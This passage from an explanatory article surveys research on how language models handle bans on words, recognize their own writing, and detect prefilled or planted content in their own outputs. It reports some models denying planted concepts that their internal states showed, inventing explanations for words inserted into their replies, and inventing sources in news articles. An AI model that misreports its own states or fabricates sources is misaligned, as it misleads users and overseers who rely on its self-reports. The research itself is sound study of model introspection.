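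The probability was highest soon after the ban and usually fell quickly as the intervening text grew longer. The researchers call this extra probability "rebound" and measure it in bits, where each bit is a doubling. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rebound averaged 2.83 bits (about a sevenfold increase) across all lengths of related text, but only 0.31 bits with repetition. The paper concludes that related text causes the strongest rebound, yet in Qwen3-14B the filler caused more than related text did (3.64 bits against 2.33). gpt-oss-20b showed hardly any rebound with any kind of text.

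These figures don't show that forbidding a word makes it more likely than not mentioning it. The researchers compared each probability with the one measured after the longest intervening texts, when the prompt still contained the ban. Any recently mentioned word would probably show the same decline, even if the prompt had asked for it. The study also measured only probabilities, not written replies, so it can't show how often the models would have written "sheep". Several of them, including GPT-2 Small, were base models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Rana's comparison of the same prompt with and without a ban is better evidence that mentioning a word can backfire.

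Mann and colleagues also switched off Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attention heads, the small units that make up its attention components, one at a time. About 27% of the more than 1,000 heads made the forbidden word more likely and 30% made it less likely, but about 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The most influential heads were in the middle layers, whereas the decisive changes in Qwen came near the end. The models and methods differ too much to tell whether these results conflict.

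In open-ended writing, a ban seems to backfire much less. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Llama-3.1-8B wrote descriptions from 136 prompts, such as a description of an arctic environment. It mentioned a particular item in 10.0% of texts when given no instruction about it, in 48.3% when told to include it, and in none when told to avoid it. The zero may be partly an artifact, because the researchers say they excluded texts that broke the ban from their analyses.

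A forbidden concept can remain active inside a model even while the model avoids the word for it. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could still detect the concept. Replacing the name with a description, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", removed neither this trace nor the slight drift toward the concept in the finished texts.

### Three ways to forbid a word

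*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of enforcing a ban using the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word for others to guess without saying any of the closely related words listed on a card. The researchers gave 194 Italian cards to two open-weight models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, and asked for descriptions of at most 30 words. They ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without written reasoning before its answer.

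The first method was a prompt that banned a list of words and any others with the same root. The second blocked words while the model wrote. One version prevented the model from ever producing a fixed set of tokens. The other checked each finished word and, if it was forbidden, went back and made the model choose again.

The third method changed Gemma's internal state as it wrote. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into thousands of components, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They found the component most active for each forbidden word and pushed the model's state away from it. The prompt for this method didn't mention the forbidden words.

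| Descriptions containing a listed word | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 52.1% | 55.2% | 45.9% |
| Ban in the prompt | 2.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Block with a fixed set of tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Block that checks each word | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Internal change | 31.4% | not tested | not tested |

Rana recommends not naming the forbidden word, but the Taboo results show that this advice has limits. Naming the words reduced Gemma's violations from 52.1% to 2.6%, while the rate was still 31.4% with the internal change, which left them unnamed. The internal change also damaged the writing, and 44.8% of the descriptions that people saw from this method switched to another language. Mentioning a word may make the model slightly more likely to use it, but when the model was likely to use it anyway, the ban prevents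 far more uses than it causes.

Written reasoning seems to have helped gpt-oss-20b considerably, perhaps because it let the model try out a description and discard it. However, only the runs with reasoning used a repetition penalty, which makes words that have already appeared less likely. The penalty may have suppressed some of the forbidden words by itself.

Blocking a word guarantees little about what a model writes instead. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word, which gave away the answer, in 17.5% of its blocked descriptions, compared with 3.1% when the ban was in the prompt and 12.9% when there was no ban. None of the prompts explicitly told it to avoid the target. But eight human players guessed the word from 38.1% of the blocked descriptions and only 23.4% of those written under a ban in the prompt. The samples were small, but the results suggest that a model can obey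 a ban by writing vaguer descriptions.

### How newer models do

Recent models usually obey a ban on a single word. Vasileva tested 36 kinds of rules on 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used a program to check every reply. The models obeyed a word ban 98% of the time on average when it was the only rule, and 87.4% of the time when the prompt contained at least eight rules. The word ban was one of only three kinds of rules that kept more than 80% of their original success rate in prompts with that many rules.

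Some of the remaining failures were probably not violations in the usual sense, because when a model didn't mark its final answer correctly, the program checked the whole reply, including any reasoning or refusal that quoted the forbidden word. The test was easier than Rana's in one respect, because the models wrote short texts on a topic and didn't need the forbidden word to answer correctly.

The same models complied with a ban on a single letter only 47% of the time, although a letter is as exact a target as a word. Banning a letter rules out much of the vocabulary, and a model that works with tokens has no direct access to their spelling. These failures could therefore come from trouble recognizing the letter, trouble avoiding it, or both.

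A model's defaults still matter in longer tasks. *Harness-IF* (2026) measured how well 12 recent models followed rules while working as coding agents. All of them did worse on rules that opposed their observed defaults, by an average of 5.81 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of rules overall and 78.6% of those that opposed its defaults, while GPT-5.5 followed 83.1% and 77.0%. Some gap is inevitable, since a model gets credit for following a rule that matches what it would have done anyway. But the gap is modest, which suggests these models can usually depart from a default when a rule requires it.

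### From forbidden words to habits of style

Avoiding a stylistic habit rarely creates the conflict that avoiding "Paris" does. The baker's notice has no single correct next sentence, and "From this week we are open on Sundays from eight" works as well as any contrast. The pull toward a particular habit is therefore weak at most points in a text, and an ordinary instruction should be enough to suppress it. Suppose the model would use a contrast in 10% of its sentences and the ban again divides the odds by 50. In a text of 50 sentences, the expected number of contrasts falls from five to about 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 10%.

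But once the model has written the first half of a contrast, it is much more likely to write the second. If "It's" then has a probability of 98%, like "Paris" after the question about France, the same ban lowers that probability only to 49%.

Models can also fail when substitutes are available. Other punctuation would have worked, but GPT-4.1 still used a third as many em dashes under an explicit ban as without one, and Lita kept using forbidden ellipses. These cases support the control account for style more directly than forbidden answers do.

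Because bans can backfire, long lists of forbidden phrases call for some caution. A list written for an older model may include many phrases that the current one hardly uses. These resemble Rana's weak-pull prompts, where the ban had almost no effect on average and sometimes introduced the word. The risk is probably small in capable models, since Claude Opus 4.6 produced no em dashes when the prompt banned them by name, but nobody has measured it for the phrases on such lists.

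None of the forbidden-word experiments tests a habit that the instruction leaves out, like the baker's "less X and more Y". Their prompts named or described what to avoid, so high scores show only that a model can avoid what someone has pointed out to it.

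## Can a model tell that a text is its own?

If an instruction doesn't point out a habit, the model has to find it without help. The simplest test of this ability is to show the model a finished text and ask where it came from. For example, the baker could paste her chatbot's first notice into a new conversation and ask whether a person or an AI wrote it, which AI model wrote it, or "Did you write this?"

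These questions call for different knowledge, though people often confuse them. The first requires knowledge of what AI writing has in common, and the second requires knowledge of how models differ. "Did you write this?" also requires the model to identify which model it is and to acknowledge the text as its own. In a new conversation it normally has no record of having written the notice, so it must judge from the style. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of cognitive tests for language models, calls this "amnesic authorship attribution".

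A model can also identify its own text by telling AI writing from human writing, which is easier than recognizing its own writing. If the baker shows the model the chatbot's notice and one she wrote herself, and asks which is its own, it only has to pick the one that sounds more like an AI.

### The dispute of 2024

Early studies had conflicting results on whether models could recognize their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarize news articles to test whether models favor text they recognize as their own. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person and had to pick its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models were best at telling their summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries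 from those of the other two models.

The models did worse when they saw a single summary and had to answer yes or no. Only GPT-4 could still usefully distinguish its own summaries from the rest, and it was strongly biased toward answering no even for its own. Yet GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both passed 90% accuracy after the researchers trained them on 500 examples, so the summaries must have contained enough clues that the models hadn't used before training.

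*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) came to a more negative conclusion a few months later. The researchers asked ten models to invent "security questions" whose answers would let them recognize themselves. All the models answered the questions, and each then tried to pick its own answer out of two, three or five. With two answers, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. The pattern hardly changed when the models were asked which answer they preferred instead of which one they had written.

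The models apparently chose the answer they judged best. A strong model that does this will often be right by accident, which might also explain part of GPT-4's success with the summaries. For a few questions, some models identified their own answers more than 90% of the time, but those answers often had a giveaway such as a stock preamble, a refusal or unusual formatting.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tried to separate knowledge of one's own style from surface cues. Llama's texts were usually longer than the alternatives, and the model used length as a clue. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its own writing from human writing, but it lost most or all of its ability to distinguish its writing from that of other chatbots. Perplexity,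 which measures how improbable a text is according to the model, was another possible cue. Llama's own texts had lower perplexity than the human ones, but its answers correlated only weakly with perplexity (0.16 at most).

The base version of the same model failed these tests. On two sets of untrimmed texts it also used length, but wrongly treated the longer text as someone else's. Ackerman and Panickssery take this as a sign that a model learns what its own output is like during post-training. The base model may also have failed just because it is bad at answering questions about itself.

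When shown one text at a time, the post-trained Llama scored between 52.3% and 65.8% on four collections of texts, where guessing would give 50%. It struggled to tell its own writing from other chatbots', so it had probably learned to recognize AI writing in general. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later tested three other small models on single texts. Their average scores were between 39% and 49%, although signals inside the models did separate their own texts from others.

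### Ten models in 2025

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with ten then-current models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, using prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts at each length.

In the first task, each model answered yes or no to whether it had written a text. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. But only one text in ten was the model's own, so always answering "no" would have scored 90%, and none of the ten models did better than that. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered "yes". GLM-4.5 answered "yes" for nearly half of all the texts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered "no" for short texts but "yes" for long ones.

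Accuracy can be misleading when most of the texts are not the model's own. Suppose a model is shown 1,000 texts, 100 of them its own, and it recognizes half of its own and wrongly claims 5% of the others. It would be right about 50 of its own texts and 855 of the others, for an accuracy of 90.5%, barely better than the 90% it would get by always saying "no". *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) therefore recommends balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on a model's own texts and on other texts. The model in this example would score 72.5%, and one that always said "no" would score 50%.

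Bai and colleagues' other figures leave little doubt that the ten models failed, though. They calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's own texts that it identified with the share of its claims of authorship that were correct. Every model scored below 30%, and answering "yes" every time would score about 18%.

The second task was to choose the author from a list of the ten models. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time at both lengths, which is what guessing would achieve. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. Only five models ever named themselves as the author of a short text, and only four as the author of a long one. Telling the models in advance that one of the ten had written the text made little difference.

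The models could mostly identify themselves. When the researchers asked "Who are you?", nine of the ten always named the right family, while GLM answered Claude half the time. The models had more trouble with exact names, and GPT-5 sometimes treated "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet. In their written reasoning, models often associated good writing with GPT and Claude, much as the models Davidson and colleagues tested had picked the best answer. GPT-5 also reasoned that it should lean toward "no" because it shouldn't claim a text without being certain. A model with that policy would fail to claim its own texts even if it identified its style perfectly.

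In one case, GPT-5 took a "not merely X but Y" sentence, the construction the baker complained about, as a sign that Claude had written the text. Gemini had written it, and Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model in the collection, while Claude used it much less. GPT-5 had completed the third of the five steps described earlier, finding the construction in a text, but attributed it to the wrong model. A model that makes this mistake about itself fails at step two, recognizing a habit as its own.

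### The best models in late 2026

More recent models do far better on the first two of the baker's questions. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web search, examples or list of candidates. (One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of AI text.)

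The first test was whether a model could tell if a person or an AI had written the prose. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94.4% across four kinds of text. It correctly identified all the human prose and 96.5% of the texts that an AI had both planned and written, but only 81.2% of those in which an AI had written or edited the prose and the ideas came from a person. In some of this last group, the AI had changed only about 2% of the words, so a perfect score may not be possible. By the same measure, GPT-4o scored 55% and GPT-5.2, from late 2025, scored 75%.

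The models rarely mistook human writing for AI writing. In a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly attributed one of 9,687 human documents to an AI. The models probably hadn't just memorized the test documents, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did almost as well on stories that appeared after their training data ended.

To answer the second question, the researchers collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Five models then tried to name the author of each text. The table shows how often they named the right company for texts from the three largest developers, and for texts the judging model had written itself.

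| Judging model | All three companies | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | The judge's own texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 95.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 68.2% | 82.7% | 32.1% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

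The three best judges were no better at identifying their own company's texts than other companies' texts. Opus 5.5 and Argon were slightly worse on their own company's texts, and worse still on texts they had written themselves. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 97.3% of Opus 5.5's texts and for all of Argon's and Sol's, which was better than those models did on their own writing. Each model wrote only about 75 texts, but there is no evidence in these results of privileged self-knowledge, which is knowledge a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same information would lack.

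Sol was the only judge that did best on its own company's texts, because it named OpenAI as the author of 71% of all the texts in the collection. Guessing OpenAI that often was bound to make it right about many of OpenAI's texts. DeepSeek's model answered OpenAI or Anthropic almost every time and never recognized a DeepSeek text.

Even Fable 5.2 attributed texts to the large companies too often. Only 51% of the texts it attributed to Anthropic were Anthropic's. If it had used the same judgments to identify Claude's texts, it would have found 99.3% of them but also mislabeled about 13% of the other texts as Claude's.

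Many of those errors involved Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models whose texts Fable 5.2 nearly always attributed to Claude. Desai and colleagues cite a report by US agencies that Kimi K3's developer trained it on data from a Claude model. They also compared the frequencies of common words, punctuation and other simple features, and found that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 write more like Claude than like GPT or Gemini. Fable 5.2 may therefore have recognized Claude's style correctly and been wrong only about the author.

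None of the five judges could reliably identify which recent model wrote a text. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Opus 5.5 never correctly named a 2026 model, including itself. The best judges usually named an older model from the same company instead. This limits a model trying to avoid its own habits, because those habits can change a lot between versions.

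The 10% in Bai and colleagues' test isn't directly comparable with the 98% or more that the best models achieve now. The earlier test counted only the exact model as correct, and by that standard Fable 5.2 was right only 10.7% of the time, although it had to tell 34 authors apart without a list to choose from. Desai and colleagues also never asked "Did you write this?", so their results aren't affected by some models' tendency not to claim a text, but they can't show how the same models would answer that question.

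Recognition may also be weaker outside ordinary prose. Barkhordar and Thapa tested computer code after normalizing it to reduce surface differences. A simple program trained to separate GPT-5's code from other models' code was still 93% to 96% accurate, but no language model that judged the same code without examples did better than 58%. Most of the language models were small or fast, so stronger models might do better.

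### How the models describe their own style

Desai and colleagues also required the judges to list the features behind each answer and quote examples from the text. They sorted hundreds of thousands of these observations into recurring traits, then kept the traits that a judge cited much more often for one company than for the others. The remaining traits make up each judge's profile of each company's style.

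According to the three best judges, GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence and often uses aphorisms. It also leaves out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude treats opposing views charitably, uses dry humor and understated endings, and puts spaces around its dashes. Gemini overuses adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, invents sources and quotations in its news articles, and mixes curly and straight quotation marks.

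Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon largely agreed on these profiles, but they agreed least about Claude. Opus 5.5 listed stories that return to their opening and opinion pieces that concede a point before answering it, while Argon listed sentences that correct themselves midway and words repeated for emphasis. Fable 5.2 found most of the traits that either of them listed. Opus 5.5 therefore described its own company's style with some success, but it missed traits that Argon, a Google model, listed.

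Argon's profile of Gemini was fairly unflattering, listing traits such as stock idioms and the repeated use of the same few names for invented people. Sol did much worse with its own company's writing. The traits it associated with GPT were mostly vague, and it cited them more often in other companies' texts than in GPT's.

The researchers measured agreement more precisely on whether a person or an AI had written the prose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the evidence that Opus 5.5, Sol and Argon cited for the same text overlapped by 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the pair. They agreed less on which evidence was decisive (0.63 to 0.68). Opus 5.5 matched the evidence, and two people checked a small sample of its matches.

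Agreement doesn't prove that the descriptions are right, because models trained on the same web pages could share the same stereotypes. A model's stated reasons may also differ from whatever produced its answer. Graphite's counts, described earlier, offer a partial check. Gemini 3.1 Pro overuses intensifiers, as its profile predicts. GPT-6 Astra overuses phrases that say what a thing isn't, which is similar to the habit the profiles attribute to GPT of spelling out what it is not claiming.

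All three judges associated spaced dashes with Claude, but Graphite found that Opus 5.5 hardly uses em dashes anymore. Opus 5.5 may have been describing older Claude models, which would help explain why it failed to recognize about one in six of its own texts. Desai and colleagues' results neither confirm this nor rule it out.

### Why recognition improved

The most likely explanation is that newer models were trained on far more AI writing. Models trained before 2023 had little of it in their training data, whereas Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI text made up 31.1% of good-quality web text from August 2026. This exposure would also explain why the judges best recognize text from the most widely used companies' models, and why they can name the exact model when it is old but rarely when it is new.

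An experiment by the blogger n8programs, in *AI Has an Eye for AI*, supports this explanation. Models had to say in one word whether each of 100 passages came from a person or an AI. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4.1 reached 71%, and by early 2026 the best GPT and Claude models were above 90%. When the prompt included four human passages and four AI passages, correctly labeled, GPT-4 rose to 85%. It could evidently detect the differences, but it needed the examples to link them to AI writing.

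On a harder set of passages, eight examples of each kind raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 72.9% to 93.8% and GPT-5.5's from 86.8% to 96.2%. The examples came from the same collection as the test passages, so the models may have learned some peculiarities of that collection. Pangram also suggested the experiment and paid for the use of the models.

Greater general ability is the main alternative explanation. In Desai and colleagues' data, accuracy on the human-or-AI question has a correlation of 0.94 with overall score on other benchmarks, across 61 models. But newer models are more capable and have also seen more AI text, so the correlation can't separate the two causes. The GPT-4 test is better evidence because it kept the same model and changed only the information in the prompt. Even with examples, GPT-4 was less accurate than the newest models were without them, and general ability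 may explain some of that gap.

Neither explanation accounts for the results of GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as good as Opus 5.5 at telling AI prose from human prose (93.4% against 93.3%) but far worse at naming the company. A model can apparently learn what AI writing has in common without learning what distinguishes its own.

If exposure is the main cause, a model will tend to lag in recognizing its own writing, because the web pages it learned from contain its predecessors' writing but none of its own. Models process some of their own output during post-training, but this didn't make Opus 5.5 and Argon better at judging their own texts than other models' texts.

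### A finished text and a draft

The broadest form of the recognition account is no longer plausible for the best models, at least for finished texts. When given a text it wrote, Opus 5.5 usually names Anthropic and can list features of the style. It can do step three, finding a habit in a text, and at least part of step two, although it recognizes Anthropic's style better than that of its own version. The account is still plausible for weaker models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and for models from 2025.

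But a judge can identify a text's author without finding every habit in it. It could recognize Claude by its quiet endings and spaced dashes without noticing "less X and more Y". Short texts also offer fewer clues. The baker's notice has about twenty words, while most of the texts in the company test had many hundreds of words and dozens of clues. These skills also may not extend to casual writing, since looking for a stiff style misled most post-trained models in the test with students' messages described earlier.

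The judges also had an advantage over a model that is writing, because their prompt gave them a complete text and told them to look for clues to its author. The baker's instruction to stop using a phrase doesn't make the chatbot do step four, which is to examine its draft in this way. A model could describe its style accurately when asked and still not notice it while writing.

The baker could check this by pasting the second notice into a new conversation and asking which phrases sound like an AI. If the chatbot picks out "less about rushing and more about good bread", it can identify the habit in finished text, and the problem probably arises while it is writing.

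## Does a model register its own words while it is writing them?

The baker's chatbot would have to detect "less about rushing and more about good bread" while writing it to drop the habit without a separate review. This is possible in principle because the chatbot's own words become part of its input. Experiments show that models react to their own words as they write them, but mostly to words that don't fit.

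### Entropy and surprise

Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities for the next token are. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and it grows as more tokens become plausible. If p_v is the probability of token v, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_v ln p_v

where the sum covers every possible token. Surprise concerns only the token that actually appears. If the model had given that token a probability of p, its surprise is

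S = −ln p

The natural logarithm gives both quantities in units called nats. Suppose a model has written "fresh" and only two words can follow:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Surprise of "bread" | Surprise of "cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bread" 90%, "cake" 10% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| "bread" 50%, "cake" 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Entropy is also the average surprise of the words the model would pick (in the first row, 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.33). So when a model samples from its own probabilities, the surprise of its text equals the model's entropy on average.

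### Less uncertainty about its own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used next-token entropy to test whether models treat on-policy text (text they generated themselves) differently from other text. The open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages. An entropy of 0.02 means that nearly all the probability is on one token, while 1.74 is equivalent to a choice among almost six equally likely tokens.

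This contrast doesn't establish recognition, because the web pages covered other subjects and lacked the formatting of a chat. Llama's replies might also be easy for any model to predict. To test this, the researchers had five post-trained models answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and measured each model's entropy on all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If Llama's answers had just been easier to predict, the other four models would also have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

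The effect was much smaller in this kind of comparison. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

The effect also depended on post-training. OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, is available in versions from successive stages of training. Its base version showed essentially no difference between its own text and other models'. Training on sample replies created a difference, but only for text in the assistant's turn of a conversation. Direct preference optimization, the method behind Boggia's earlier adapter, extended the difference to text in other positions, and training on checkable tasks widened it. The first two methods don't train a model on text it has just written, so the effect doesn't require such training.

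G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition. But lower entropy doesn't require anything like the thought "I wrote this". A model's own text may just contain few surprises, which could make the next token easier to predict.

### How one word affects the next

To test that possibility, the researchers took a fixed passage, added a single token that ranged from likely to unlikely, and measured how the entropy changed. With H for the entropy before the token and H′ for the entropy after it, the results roughly followed a straight line:

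(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

S − H is the token's excess surprise, or how far its surprise exceeded the average implied by the model's probabilities. The slope a was similar for a base model reading web text and for a post-trained model reading web text or starting a chat reply. In all three cases, a token that was more surprising than expected left the model less certain about what came next. β is the change in entropy after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. It was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in chat.

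G. and Lindsey also found a pattern in Llama's internal state that tracks how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the state toward high surprise raised entropy, and pushing it toward low surprise lowered entropy. Pushing the state along a similar pattern for entropy itself had almost no effect, so the result doesn't hold for every pattern researchers can read from the model.

Llama thus carries a running signal of how unexpected the last word was, and that signal influences what it writes next. However, the researchers ran some of these tests only on Llama, and all the models they studied were much less capable than the best of 2026. They also don't establish how a model distinguishes its own text from other text. It might use its style, its usual character or its earlier plans.

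### Asking the model whether it wrote the words

A developer can often insert a prefill, which is text at the start of the model's reply that the model then continues. G. and Lindsey gave Llama open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and started its answer with "Haggis is". The rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. The same happened in all eight subject areas they tried. Without a prefill, Llama tended to answer the open requests with the same few topics, so the prefill probably clashed with a topic it had already chosen.

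The researchers then told Llama that its answer had a 50% chance of containing a prefill and had it report, after answering, whether its opening had been prefilled. In five subject areas it reliably detected short prefills, assigning "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the information Llama had stored while reading the open request with what it stores for the matching specific one, the probability dropped to 0.16 in one area and below 0.01 in the other four. They could also get Llama to report a prefill that didn't exist by creating the reverse mismatch.

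The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after Llama had finished its answer. So the model compares the answer with the request when it has to give a verdict, and the verdict need not reflect anything that happened during writing. The silent surprise signal wasn't involved. Applying only the part of the replacement that overlapped with the patterns for surprise and entropy didn't change the verdict, and applying the rest reproduced the full effect.

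Llama's reaction to an unexpected word can therefore differ from its report of that reaction. If the baker's chatbot works like Llama, its answer to "Did you notice you were doing it again?" would be weak evidence of what happened while it was writing.

Newer models also report prefills imperfectly. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into replies about harmless preferences, such as small-studio games versus blockbusters. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%, depending on the text's position, and never disowned an unaltered reply.

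Style strongly affected whether the Claude models flagged an insertion. When another model reworded an insertion but kept its argument, the odds of flagging it rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash showed no such effect. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced earlier replies in ordinary conversations and simply asked models to continue. The models almost never remarked on the replacement, so a high score on the direct question is weak evidence of what a model does unasked.

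### The Assistant as the standard of comparison

A model can write as a pirate or a librarian, which makes it less clear which text counts as its "own". Post-training gives it a default character, usually called the Assistant, which answers unless someone requests another. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries of news articles as 22 characters. G. then had the same model, playing either the Assistant or one of those characters, say whether it had written each summary.

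When playing the Assistant, Llama gave the answer "Me" an average probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for summaries it had written in its normal voice, and close to zero for human ones. The average was 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian and 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. It claimed summaries by its base version about as confidently as those in its normal voice. Llama was evidently judging whether a summary sounded like the Assistant, which is not quite the same as judging who wrote it.

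Entropy predicted many of these answers. G. compared Llama's entropy on each character's text when Llama read it in the Assistant's role and in that character's role. The higher the Assistant's entropy was relative to the character's, the less likely the Assistant was to claim the text, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 characters. But Llama also denied having written passages it had memorized, such as famous lines by Shakespeare, even though its entropy on them was very low.

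When Llama played distinctive roles like the pirate and the dragon, the best predictor of a claim was how much lower the entropy was in that role than it would have been for the Assistant. G. tried 22 other characters as the reference point, and the Assistant ranked in the top three for seven of the eight most distinctive roles. But it ranked near the bottom for roles that resembled the Assistant.

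G. suggests that the model compares two possible authors of the text, its current role and the Assistant, but calls this mechanism speculative. If the mechanism is real, a default habit would be evidence that the text is the model's own, because the Assistant normally writes that way.

### Planting a word before the model writes it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, tested whether the company's models check their words against what they had been about to write. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to answer with the first word it thought of, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

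Lindsey then added a pattern representing bread to the model's internal state in advance. To find this pattern, Lindsey recorded the model's state when it was about to discuss bread and subtracted its average state for other topics. Adding the pattern while the model read the sentence made it more likely to accept "bread" as intentional, often with an invented explanation. A pattern for an unrelated concept had less effect, and adding the bread pattern after the inserted word didn't have a similar effect.

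The model must therefore have used something it had computed before the word appeared. Someone reading only the conversation has no access to that computation, so this is evidence of a limited kind of privileged self-knowledge. The tests on finished texts didn't find this. Of the Claude models Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the strongest effect.

In a related experiment, Lindsey told the model that a concept might have been planted and asked whether it detected one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected the concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials. When the question was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested real detection. Lindsey stresses that models usually fail, that the results may depend on the few prompts used, and that models never encounter planted concepts in training. The abilities may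 also come from several narrow mechanisms rather than a general capacity for self-inspection.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection test with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models. At the most favorable layer, Qwen3-235B reported a planted concept in 53.9% of its usable replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the researchers had planted.

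Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is. Part of the detection rate may reflect a tendency to say yes. At one setting, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, but it reported a planted concept more often than that.

Some models register more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had planted a concept while its internal state showed clear signs of one, though these signs weakened in the last layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, attributes the ability to detect planted concepts largely to post-training and describes it as a form of anomaly detection. It also reports that disabling the model's tendency to refuse improved detection by about 50%.

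### Would a habit surprise the model?

None of these experiments examined habits of style. They suggest a reason a model might overlook its own stylistic habits, but the argument below is an inference, not a finding from any of the papers.

The model's signals respond to departures from what it predicts, such as an improbable word, an unfamiliar style or a planted concept. A default habit departs from human writing, but the model gives it a high probability. Suppose the chatbot has written "This isn't just a new opening day." and gives "It's" a 98% probability of being the next word. The surprise of "It's" is only 0.02 nats, while the surprise of "From", with a probability of 1%, would be 4.6 nats. A monitor that responds to surprise would react to the plain sentence starting with "From" and miss the habit.

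The argument is weaker for the first words of a habit. A model can use a contrast far more often than people do and still begin only one sentence in ten that way. A first word with a 10% probability has a surprise of 2.3 nats, which isn't low. But if the alternatives are about equally improbable, the word has little excess surprise, and nothing distinguishes it from an ordinary opening.

An instruction can also make a habit more surprising. If a ban cuts the probability of "It's" to 2% and the model writes it anyway, the word's surprise is 3.9 nats, and the monitor might detect it. If the ban only cuts the probability to 49%, the surprise is 0.7 nats. A habit the instruction doesn't name, such as "less X and more Y", may be no more surprising than before. So if models rely on such a monitor, it should work best for named habits that the instruction has already made rare.

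This would support the recognition account only at step four, where the model spots a habit in its own draft, and only while it is writing. The model could still find the habit later if asked, since its explicit judgments don't depend on surprise alone. No one has shown that models use the surprise signal to catch mistakes of style. G. and Lindsey measured the signal's effect on entropy and report averages over all tokens, with no separate figures for overused words or constructions.

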